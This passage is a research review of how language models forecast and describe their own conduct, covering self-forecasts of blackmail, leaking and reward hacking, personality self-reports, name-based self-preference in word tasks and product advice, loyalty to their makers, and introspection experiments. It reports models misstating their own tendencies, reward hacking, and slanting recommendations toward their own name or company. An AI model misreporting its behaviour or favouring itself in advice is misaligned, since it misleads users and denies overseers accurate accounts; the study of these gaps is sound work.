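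The bias figures also leave out some denials that may have been correct. In nine combinations of model and evaluation, the model never showed the behaviour. GPT-5.5, for example, did nothing harmful in any of the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar dropped these cases because a correlation can't be calculated without variation, but a forecast of 0% would have been correct.

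### Whether the models favour themselves

A model might be franker about a vague group like "capable AI agents in general" than about any particular system. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by asking each of the six smaller models about itself and about the other five by name. When asked about using a forbidden tool, every model gave practically the same denial for every system. Their answers about sycophancy barely differed between systems. In these two tests, the models made the same flattering forecast for named rivals as for themselves, which is evidence against a double standard in their own favour.

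The wording may also turn a forecast into a promise, as with Moran's gambler, who says "no" because he has resolved to stop. Asking for a number out of 100 didn't prevent this. In a version of the test where only the subject of the question changed, 72% of the answers about "you" were zero, compared with 49% of those about an AI assistant. When the models saw the exact items, the answer about "you" was zero and the one about an AI assistant was above zero in 27% of pairs, while the reverse happened in 3%. A model would also write "I would not" about itself, and then explain that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a user's confidence and would certainly give in.

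The models predicted less reward hacking from themselves when the behaviour was described more plainly. Given a vague description of the reward-hacking test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would take the higher-scoring option 75% of the time. When told that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, it predicted 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44% to 8%. More information should have improved these predictions, so the models seem to have been responding to how bad the behaviour sounded.

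That suggests a stated ideal, with little sign of accurate self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique for embarrassing topics, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item shows how common it is without anyone having to admit to it. Forecasts made this way had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour.

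*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) had models state their safety rules and then gave them requests that tested those rules. In 82% of the violations, a model had said it would always refuse and then complied. GPT-4.1, for instance, ruled out all help with burglary, but later advised a user who wanted to convince a neighbour that part of the neighbour's yard was really the user's. Few people would call that burglary, so some of these violations may come from how the researchers categorised the requests.

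Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of levels between "you" and AI agents after they had seen the test results, so it describes the data rather than testing a prediction. They had correctly predicted that self-forecasts would be too low. Of the 13 outcomes they specified beforehand, nine held, one partly held and three did not. The evaluations are all public, and the study couldn't detect whether a model recognised a test and behaved better because of it. It also couldn't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its tendencies from one that misreports them. They also experimented with training models on their own records, which bears on whether a gap can be closed.

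### Questionnaires about character

Few other studies ask models to forecast a specific act. More often, researchers give models a personality questionnaire, and critics object that questions written for people may not suit a chatbot. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addresses this objection with 300 new questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

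The models also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same traits. The correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings averaged 0.09 across the five traits, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. A high correlation would have meant, for example, that the models that call themselves guarded were also the ones people found guarded. The human ratings were noisy, but not noisy enough to explain the low correlation, since their agreement with the ratings of a panel of AI judges was 0.51.

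The clearest result is for guardedness, the trait people agreed on most. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' own descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be chance.

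Contreras's results are evidence that the models know themselves poorly, or that the questionnaire fails to measure the self-knowledge they have. Questions about general habits and questions about concrete scenarios produced unrelated rankings of the models, even when they targeted the same tendency. The results can't show a double standard, because no question was about another agent. They also can't show whether the models all overrate themselves by the same amount, because the correlations would stay the same if all 25 rated themselves one point too high.

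Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, also tested 25 models and found that the models' self-reported values poorly predicted the advice they gave. For example, models agreed that one should think before acting but then often recommended the impulsive option. Giving advice is part of an assistant's conduct, but a model's advice may differ from how it would act itself.

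### Claims of altruism

The same problem affects a study that seems to measure self-flattery directly. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) had 24 models rate their own altruism on 15 statements and then make 17 choices between a selfish and a generous option. The models' self-ratings came to 77.5% of the maximum, but they chose the generous option only 65.6% of the time. Andric calls this 11.9-point difference overconfidence. It was largest for Grok 4 Fast, which rated itself at 89% but chose the generous option 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81% and chose the generous option 85% of the time.

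However, the two percentages measure different things. The first, 77.5%, is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%. It doesn't predict how often the model would be generous. The second depends on which choices Andric included. One was whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a sensible adviser might advise waiting. With easier choices, the gap could have disappeared. In a pilot study that also offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time, so the final choices, which left it out, forced the models away from what they would otherwise have recommended.

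The choices were also advice to a friend, as Andric acknowledges. A model can consistently hold itself to a generous standard without telling a friend to give away all of a $100 windfall. The 11.9 points are therefore weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, since they could equally reflect an ideal that the model endorses when rating itself. To test for a double standard, one would have the models rate "a capable AI assistant" on the same 15 statements.

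### Reporting a friend's crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares a model's answer about itself with its answer about others. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read short cases in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models answered yes or no to one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether "you" report it.

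On average, the models said that they would report the wrongdoing in more than 90% of cases, and that people would in about half. They predicted that people would report less often when the culprit was close to the witness. When asked about a best friend caught in a burglary, o3-mini predicted that loyalty would keep many people silent, but judged that reporting was right. The models' answers about themselves were much closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions for people. An earlier version of the study, *Mind the Gap*, suggests that models answering as themselves may be bound by a duty to uphold fairness and safety.

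This looks like a stated ideal. A chat model doesn't witness burglaries, so it has no record to base a forecast on, and "yes" is the answer that suits a well-behaved assistant. Models choose honesty and good conduct when they describe such an assistant. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) had four models compare 32 qualities of an AI in pairs, and honesty came first, winning 84.3% of its comparisons.

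The gap between "you" and "people" is not a double standard either, because predicting that people will stay silent doesn't excuse them. The two questions may also describe different cases. The culprit is always the witness's friend or relative, described in terms like "their best friend", so "you" could be a bystander with no loyalty to anyone. Nobody measured what people do in these cases, so the models' estimate of one half may be about right or far too low.

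In a follow-up with four versions of OLMo, an open model, three fit this pattern, saying that they would report crimes more often than people would, but the fourth gave 60% for itself and 75% for people. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to the "you" question only 82% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the other two models, so its figure for itself comes from a narrower set of cases. Neither version of the study included the same question about another AI system, so the models may expect any assistant to be just as ready to report crimes.

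## How models judge which system deserves trust

Psychologists commonly divide trustworthiness into competence (having the skills for the task), benevolence (wanting what is good for the person who depends on you) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). Ratings of an assistant's reliability and honesty concern its competence and integrity, but leave out its benevolence. A model might consider another AI as accurate and truthful as itself but still trust it less, suspecting that it steers parents towards a sponsor's medicines.

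The three parts also matter more in some decisions than in others. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) gave five OpenAI and Google models descriptions of people who were high or low in each quality. The models then decided how far to rely on each person. The table shows how strongly GPT-5's trust correlated with each quality.

| Decision | Competence | Benevolence | Integrity |
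|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to leave children with a babysitter | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Rating of a senior manager | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Size of a loan | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Size of a donation | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Kindness affected GPT-5's trust in a babysitter but hardly affected its trust in a borrower. If a model assumes that it and another AI have different jobs, it may trust them differently even when it gives them the same trait ratings. Suppose it rates both at 6 for reliability and 3 for honesty. The trust rating is 5.1 if reliability gets 70% of the weight and honesty gets the rest, but 3.9 if reliability gets only 30%. Giving both agents the same job in the vignette rules out this explanation for a difference in trust.

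Lerman and Dover studied trust in people, so the weights may differ for trust in AI systems. They also found that people tend to see a competent person as kind and honest too, while models judge the three qualities more independently. A model's rating of an assistant's reliability may therefore reveal less about its overall trust in that assistant than a person's rating would.

### Good words for one's own name

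*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) describes 72 experiments on whether models favour their own name over a rival's. Most of them used a word-pairing task. The model receives 16 words, half good ("peace", "smart") and half bad ("war", "dumb"), and writes either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. Its score is the share of words for which it gives itself a good word or its rival a bad one. A model with no preference would average 50%.

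In their public chat apps, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, the preference vanished. The model scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini.

In the apps, a system prompt had told each model its name. Without one, GPT-4o routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude it was. Lehr and colleagues therefore added the line "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", and the preference returned. They then tried false names, including Kingo, an invented model. The table shows how often each model placed words in favour of its real name.

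| Model and comparison | Told its real name | Told it was the other model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 91% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Kingo | 92% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 90% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Kingo | 92% | 6% |

Neither model could have learned anything good about Kingo, so a favourable reputation can't explain why they preferred it when told it was their name. The result also held for words people might use to assess an assistant, such as "accurate", "reliable" and "trustworthy". On these words, GPT-4o scored 99% with its real name and 0% with Gemini's.

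These percentages make the preference look stronger than the task can show, because the model has to choose a name for every word and can't call the two systems equal. Even without a name, GPT-4o rarely split the good words evenly. Of 240 conversations comparing GPT with Claude, 120 favoured GPT, 118 favoured Claude and two were ties. The scores varied almost as much as scores between 0 and 100% can, so in most conversations one system must have received nearly all the good words and the other nearly all the bad ones. Adding a name made the model favour the same system nearly every time. A score of 94% therefore measures how consistently the model favours itself, and even a very slight preference could produce it.

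### Priming and role-play

A model may favor a name simply because the prompt mentions it, an effect psychologists call priming. Lehr and colleagues tested this by telling models which system they were not. If priming were the whole explanation, "You are not ChatGPT" should raise GPT-4o's preference for GPT about as much as "You are ChatGPT" does.

The researchers compared the effects of denying a model's real name and denying its rival's in six cases. In three, denying the real name clearly lowered the model's preference for it, and in a fourth the difference was too small to be sure of. The other two went the opposite way, as expected from priming. Priming may therefore contribute something, but it can't account for the large effects in the main experiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the name "Gemini" in all of these tests, whichever name the prompt denied, so its preference for that name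 didn't depend entirely on the prompt.

A model might also favour ChatGPT because it is playing the part of ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", reasoning that a model playing a part would behave differently if the part required fairness. GPT-4o's score fell from 94% to 84%, and it refused the task in 65 of 480 conversations. Gemini's score stayed at 99%.

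This is weaker evidence against role-play than Lehr and colleagues suggest. Even when instructed to play ChatGPT fairly, the model is still playing ChatGPT and must still put one of two names next to "dumb".

Lehr and colleagues also replaced the names with pronouns and left out the system prompt. GPT-4o paired good words with "I" and "we" and bad words with "they" and "them" at least 98% of the time, and Gemini did so about 80% of the time. No prompt assigned the models a role, but if Marks and colleagues are right that a chat model answers by default as a character called the Assistant, they were playing one anyway. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the association from ordinary language. That leaves open whether the association amounts to a self-concept.

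### A job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot

The word task doesn't show whether a preference for a name affects advice. Lehr and colleagues therefore wrote three vignettes in which an organisation asks for help with a decision:

- A marketing firm is considering a job candidate who expects one AI model to transform life on Earth and calls another mediocre.
- A software firm is considering a security product that runs on one model, because its maker thinks that model far better than the rival.
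- A hospital is considering a medical chatbot that runs on one model. A sales representative says that this model is more honest and knows more medicine than the one in a competing chatbot.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered four questions about each case on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers swapped the two AI models in the text and varied the name the system prompt gave the model being tested. They collected 240 responses for each combination, or 11,520 in all.

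The largest effect was in the hospital case. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave the chatbot an average safety rating of 4.77 if it ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When GPT-4o was told it was Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 for GPT and 5.11 for Gemini. Most differences were smaller, often less than a quarter of a point.

Lehr and colleagues also calculated that a randomly chosen rating of the self-aligned option, the one connected with the name in the prompt, would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other option 65.6% of the time. The models never chose between the two options directly, so this figure estimates how often the self-aligned option would be chosen if someone always took the higher-rated one.

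| Model | Name in the prompt | Average advantage of the self-aligned option | How often it would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Its own | +0.17 points | 69% |
| GPT-4o | A rival's | +0.22 points | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Its own | −0.01 points | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A rival's | +0.26 points | 71% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no overall preference when the prompt gave its real name. It seems to have rated options connected with its rivals about 0.13 points higher regardless of the name it was given, while the name shifted its ratings by another 0.13 points toward options connected with that name. These effects cancelled out when the name was true and added up when it was false. Chat apps normally give a model its real name, so the average for true names, about 60%, is the closest figure to ordinary use.

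Lehr and colleagues call the effects statistically large, but that depends on how little the models' answers vary. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. GPT-4o rated the security product 0.15 points higher when the product ran on GPT rather than Claude. The spread was only 0.16 points, so d was 0.98, which researchers consider large. GPT-4o also rated the hospital's chatbot 0.15 points higher when the chatbot ran on GPT rather than Gemini, but the spread was about 0.37 points, so d was 0.41. If people's ratings had a spread of 1.5 points, the same difference would give a d of 0.10.

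The bias can still do harm when variation is low. If a hospital compares two equally good chatbots and buys the one with the higher rating, a consistent advantage of 0.15 points will usually decide the purchase, though it will rarely matter if one product is half a point better. The 65.6% figure therefore applies to close contests. It also comes from only three stories, and asking about the same story 240 times doesn't show how a model would judge a different one.

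The vignettes also don't isolate a preference for one's own name, because the candidate who praises GPT insults its rival in the same sentence. A low rating could be a response to the insult. But the comparison does meet one condition for a double standard that most self–other gaps don't. Telling GPT-4o that it is Gemini provides no evidence that a chatbot running on Gemini is safer, so such evidence can't justify a change in the safety rating. An instruction to be neutral hardly helped here either, although a model could have complied by giving both products the same rating. In the six comparisons repeated with this instruction, the self-aligned option's win rate fell only from 66.1% to 64.9%.

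### Testing newer models

Lehr and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which date from 2024 and early 2025, for the main experiments partly because they were easy to mislead about their identity. Four reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, named the right model family or company in nearly every trial, even without a system prompt, so a false name might influence such models less.

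In January 2026, the same team repeated the word task with Llama 3.3, Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. All four favoured their real name when the prompt supplied it, with scores from 64% for Llama to 99% for Qwen. Giving them a rival's name instead reversed the preference in three of them and reduced DeepSeek's from 96% to 61%. These models came from four other companies, but none was released in 2026, and the team didn't repeat the vignettes with them. No independent team seems to have repeated either experiment on models from 2026.

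The closest evidence on current models is about how they judge the companies that made them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompts and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more favourable answers about their own company than about the others. The study found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

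In one extreme example, the story reported that xAI's Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 advised the user to change nothing and counted xAI's quick response in the company's favour. On a scale where 1 means always favourable about one's own company and always unfavourable about others, xAI's models scored 0.15. A difference of that size would be hard to notice in a single conversation. It could be a deliberate choice by the company or a side effect of training, and the experiment can't show which.

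Loyalty to a maker may also depend on the question. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, in prompts that mentioned investing in a particular company. A model biased towards its maker could give a lower probability when the investment was in that maker. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 showed no such bias towards OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against its maker, giving a probability about 1.2% higher when the investment was Google. Forecasting a market leaves less room for excuses than discussing a scandal, which may be why OpenAI's models were partial in the other study but GPT-5.5 was not in this one.

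A model can also favor a better-known name over one linked to its own company. In the word task, GPT-4o strongly preferred OpenAI to Google when told that it was ChatGPT, but it still gave more of the good words to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, than to OpenAI's Sam Altman. The false name changed how strongly GPT-4o preferred Pichai, but it still preferred him to Altman.

### Machines compared with people

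A model that favours its own name doesn't necessarily favour machines. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged car accidents where the driver was either a person or a machine. In one story, a vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated the machine's blame at 6.7 and the human driver's at 3.8. Human participants also blamed the machine more, but by a smaller margin, 6.7 to 5.2.

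However, the question about the machine covered "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", while the question about the person covered the driver alone. A company can deserve blame for a badly designed car, so some of the difference may be reasonable. In another set of accidents, the researchers asked about the driverless car alone. GPT-4 still judged the car's actions slightly more harmful than a human driver's, but held the car less responsible in two of the four stories. It often explained that a car has no intentions and that the car's developers share the responsibility. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the judgments depend on whether "the machine" includes its maker.

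A model's apparent preference for people or machines can also depend on how researchers ask. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models how far they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight trusted the human more on average, by between 5 and 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100. The word "expert" probably explains part of this gap, since trust in the algorithm rose when the researchers called it an "expert algorithm". Trust fell when the researchers called it an "LLM agent", so the models rated systems of their own kind below a plain algorithm.

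Bo and colleagues then showed the models ten predictions each by the human and the algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half the trials, so a good judge would bet on it half the time. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models bet on it 70% of the time. Many models were more likely to recognise the better predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the human. The main results come from models available in mid-2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, but they suggest that ratings alone can be a misleading measure of trust.

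### A shared taste for AI writing

In the experiments so far, the models knew who or what they were judging. They may favour AI-written text even when it isn't labelled. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time.

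The models' preference for AI-written descriptions could be self-preference if each model especially liked its own writing. Żatuchin (2026) checked this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* by reanalysing the data, which was possible because the same five models had written the AI descriptions. For products, the models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time on average, and chose other models' descriptions over the human ones 77.5% of the time. Żatuchin calls this difference of 1.3 percentage points the own-model premium.

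The premium was 5.4 points for films and −1.0 for papers. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin checked how easily chance could produce this by calculating the premium for all 120 ways of matching the five judges with the five writers. In 17 of them, it was at least as large as the real one. The study would probably have detected a premium of 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one remains possible.

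The five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and the paper discloses that whether models share the same preferences affects the company's business. But the result fits Chae and colleagues' finding that judges clearly favour their own selections only when those are labelled. Laurito and colleagues found a preference for a style of writing, which a model can have without recognising any of the text as its own.

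### Which "other" the test uses

These preferences can have opposite effects on the answer to a single question. Suppose a model rates itself 0.6 points above AI systems in general, and rates those systems 0.9 points below human professionals. Its rating of itself would be 0.6 points higher than its rating of the other system in a matched pair of "you" and "another AI", but 0.3 points lower in a pair of "you" and "a pharmacist". The model would appear biased toward itself in the first test and against itself in the second, even though it rated itself the same in both.

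The hospital's choice of a chatbot could involve all four attitudes. An assistant might favour the product that runs on a model with its own name, and also excuse a scandal at the company that made them both. If the alternative is nurses answering patients' questions, it might say it trusts the nurses more but choose the chatbot after seeing both records. And if a person wrote the proposal for hiring nurses while an AI wrote the one for the chatbot, the assistant might prefer the chatbot's proposal for its style. Rewriting both proposals in the same style and removing the names would eliminate two of these influences, but the assistant would still know it was comparing a machine with people.

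## What a gap shows about a model's picture of itself

Suppose an experimenter asks a model to imagine 100 conversations in which an assistant gives a wrong dose of paracetamol, and to estimate in how many the assistant would notice and correct the mistake. The model answers 95 for itself and 80 for another AI. These numbers are invented, but Blandfort and Pawar found a gap of the same size when models forecast misconduct. At least four things could produce the 15-point gap, and only one of them is the model's knowledge of itself.

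### Four explanations of one gap

The model may know its own tendencies in a way that nobody else can. Its answer and its behaviour come from the same weights, so information about how it handles mistakes could shape the answer even if no one has measured it. Researchers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or your words. If the model's forecast of 95 comes from such knowledge, it should stay the same when the prompt gives the model a rival's name. Another model predicting the same conversations should do worse. Showing the model its track record should change little, because its forecast was already right.

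Alternatively, the model may have no information specific to itself. Its training data includes a great deal about AI assistants, so it could start from a general estimate of 80 and add 15 points because the question is about "you". In that case, an outside model should predict its behaviour about as accurately as the model itself does. Replacing "you" with "a capable AI assistant" should remove the extra 15 points without making the forecast less accurate.

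A third possibility is that the model favours whatever name the prompt gives it. People write more warmly about "us" than about "them", and a model could have learned to do the same. If a GPT model is told that it is Gemini, it should give Gemini the 95. It should still favour Gemini when the question uses that name instead of "you". Showing it a track record should change little, since the preference was never based on evidence.

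Finally, the 95 may be a habit of speech rather than an actual estimate. Post-training rewards replies that people like, and people like an assistant that promises to admit its mistakes. A model could learn to make that promise whenever someone asks about its honesty, regardless of its name or track record. If so, the promise should disappear when the question no longer sounds like it is about the assistant.

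| Source of the gap | The prompt supplies a rival's name | Another model answers | The prompt supplies a track record | "A capable AI assistant" replaces "you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | No change | Less accurate about this model | Forecast barely moves | Less accurate |
| General picture plus flattery | Little change | About as accurate | Forecast moves towards the record | As accurate, less flattering |
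| Liking for the assigned name | Favour moves to the new name | Favours its own name | Favour remains | Favour disappears |
| Trained manner of speaking | Little change | Makes the same promise about itself | Answer ignores the record | Promise disappears |

The table describes pure cases, and a real model could combine several of them.

### What the earlier results rule out

Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers about themselves predicted the models' behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. This is evidence against models having private knowledge of themselves. It fits the view that a model's picture of itself is its picture of AI agents in general, made more flattering.

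A trained manner of speaking could also explain part of the gap, since many of the answers about "you" were exactly zero. The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when models see their own track record. Models that saw their record made somewhat better forecasts, which wouldn't happen if their answers were completely fixed. But the improvement was small, so stock answers could still account for much of the gap.

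When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, its preference in a word-pairing task reversed almost completely. Only a liking for the assigned name predicts this result. But the effect on advice was much smaller, and in two of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models made practically the same forecasts for named rivals as for themselves. The liking may affect a model's product recommendations a good deal but its forecasts of its own behavior very little.

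Chae and colleagues' judges gave higher ratings to sets labelled "your own selection", but this result is harder to interpret. A judge may have assumed that it generally does good work, or it may favour anything it is told is its own. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the judge that readers had disliked its past selections and liked the other model's. If the increase in ratings then shrinks, it came from a belief about quality.

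### From a high rating to a valued self

If a self-model is any information inside a model that guides its answers about itself, then even "assistants are honest" counts as one. Concluding from the 95 and the 80 that the model has a picture of itself and values it is therefore interesting only if the information is about this particular system and the higher number expresses some kind of regard for it.

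A gap shows something about a model's picture of itself only if "you" in the question refers to the system that is answering. In G.'s experiment, Llama claimed sentences as its own when they suited its current role, whether or not it had written them in that role, and GPT-4o took on a rival's name after one line of text. In these models, "you" seems to refer to whoever the prompt describes.

The number must also come from the model's regard for itself rather than its beliefs about how well it performs. A driver with no accidents can think she is better than average without being fond of herself, and a model may rate itself higher because it believes newer assistants make fewer mistakes. But Grok 4.3's response to Chae and colleagues' labels showed that belief can't explain everything.

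Even this doesn't show that the model values itself, and the name reversals don't rule it out. A parent who can't pick out her child's drawing will still be fond of whichever one the teacher says is his, and GPT-4o could likewise favour itself consistently while being wrong about who it is. In these experiments, the model gives nothing up by rating itself highly. If it valued itself, that should also affect choices where favouring itself means giving something up, such as whether to recommend its own product to a hospital when the task is to find the safest one and the rival's record is plainly better.

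### Predicting one's own answers

An outsider may predict a model badly only because it lacks data about that model. To control for this, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained two models on the same facts about Llama 3.1 70B. They fine-tuned Llama itself on many questions such as "If you had to complete this sentence, what would be the second character of your reply?", along with the correct answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same information. Llama had to answer these questions without writing the reply first.

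On sets of prompts that neither model had seen in training, Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. Superior ability can't explain Llama's advantage, because GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own replies (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o's (36.6%). More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's replies levelled off at 35.2%.

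Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it about the change. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The team suggests that the model simulates itself by computing the start of its reply internally and then identifying the second character.

This is good evidence for private knowledge, but of a limited kind. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Even afterwards, they couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5% of the time. Llama therefore had no advantage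 in predicting whether it would give in to a doubtful user, which is much closer to the conduct in an honesty vignette than the second character of a reply is.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for a model's advantage in predicting itself. Similar models predict each other well, and a model is most similar to itself. When the study controlled for similarity, models' judgements about grammar showed no special connection to their own internal probabilities.

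Later tests disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the outsider predicted each model as well as the model predicted itself. Both models are small, and GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in the original experiment, so a model may need to be stronger to have an advantage in predicting itself.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite result for explanations. A model's own explanations made its behaviour easier to predict than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from written reasoning that the other model couldn't see, but the Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning, also showed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed.

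A correct self-report doesn't require private access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a model that correctly reported its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The report followed the style of the text the model had just written, and another model could infer the setting equally well from the same text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, suggests that apparent introspection may be general reasoning about this type of system. That would favour the explanation that a model's answers about itself come from a general picture of AI assistants.

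### Noticing a planted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested self-knowledge by changing a model's activations, the patterns of numbers a network produces as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the pattern that goes with a concept such as "bread" and added it to a Claude model's activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought.

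Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, noticed and correctly named a planted concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never claimed to detect one. In the successful trials, it reported detecting the concept before writing any related word, so it can't have inferred the concept from its own reply. Its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions stayed negative, so the planted concepts didn't simply make it say "yes" more often.

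The model may still have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) checked this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials where they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They couldn't alter Claude's activations, so they used open models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed a version of Lindsey's test, but often reported the new prompts as planted thoughts too. When the researchers offered "manipulation by text" as a third answer, Llama scored near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

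Singh and colleagues add that success wouldn't prove self-monitoring, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. By their account, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also argues that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept behind it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect planted thoughts to post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a planted thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The chat version made no false claims, but at one setting it detected only 10.8% of the planted thoughts. When the researchers disabled the internal direction that drives refusals, detection rose to 63.8%, with false claims in 7.3% of the control trials. The chat version apparently had information about its state, but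 a trained reluctance to claim thoughts kept that information out of its answers. Training a model to talk about itself in a certain way can therefore hide self-knowledge it has, as well as make it appear to have self-knowledge it lacks.

### Recognising one's own words

Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to implicit attribution. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's turn as its answer. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had planted the concept "bread" in Claude's activations before the inserted word, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Planting the concept after the word had no such effect.

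A transcript doesn't show who wrote which words, but a model's earlier activations retain a trace of what it was about to write, and some models use that trace. This might be why Khullar and colleagues found that models were more lenient towards text they had just generated than towards text from elsewhere.

That trace is gone outside the original conversation. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write 2,000 texts and then pick each text's author from a list of the ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. No more than five of the ten ever named themselves.

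In their written reasoning, the models associated good writing with a few leading companies, and GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, called itself Claude half the time when asked who it was. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship.

GPT-4 did better in Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, but that task was easier than picking one author from ten. If models generally can't recognise their own text, they can't be favouring it for being theirs. Any self-preference in unlabelled comparisons would then have to come from preferences that shape both how a model writes and how it judges.

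### Knowing a state and knowing a habit

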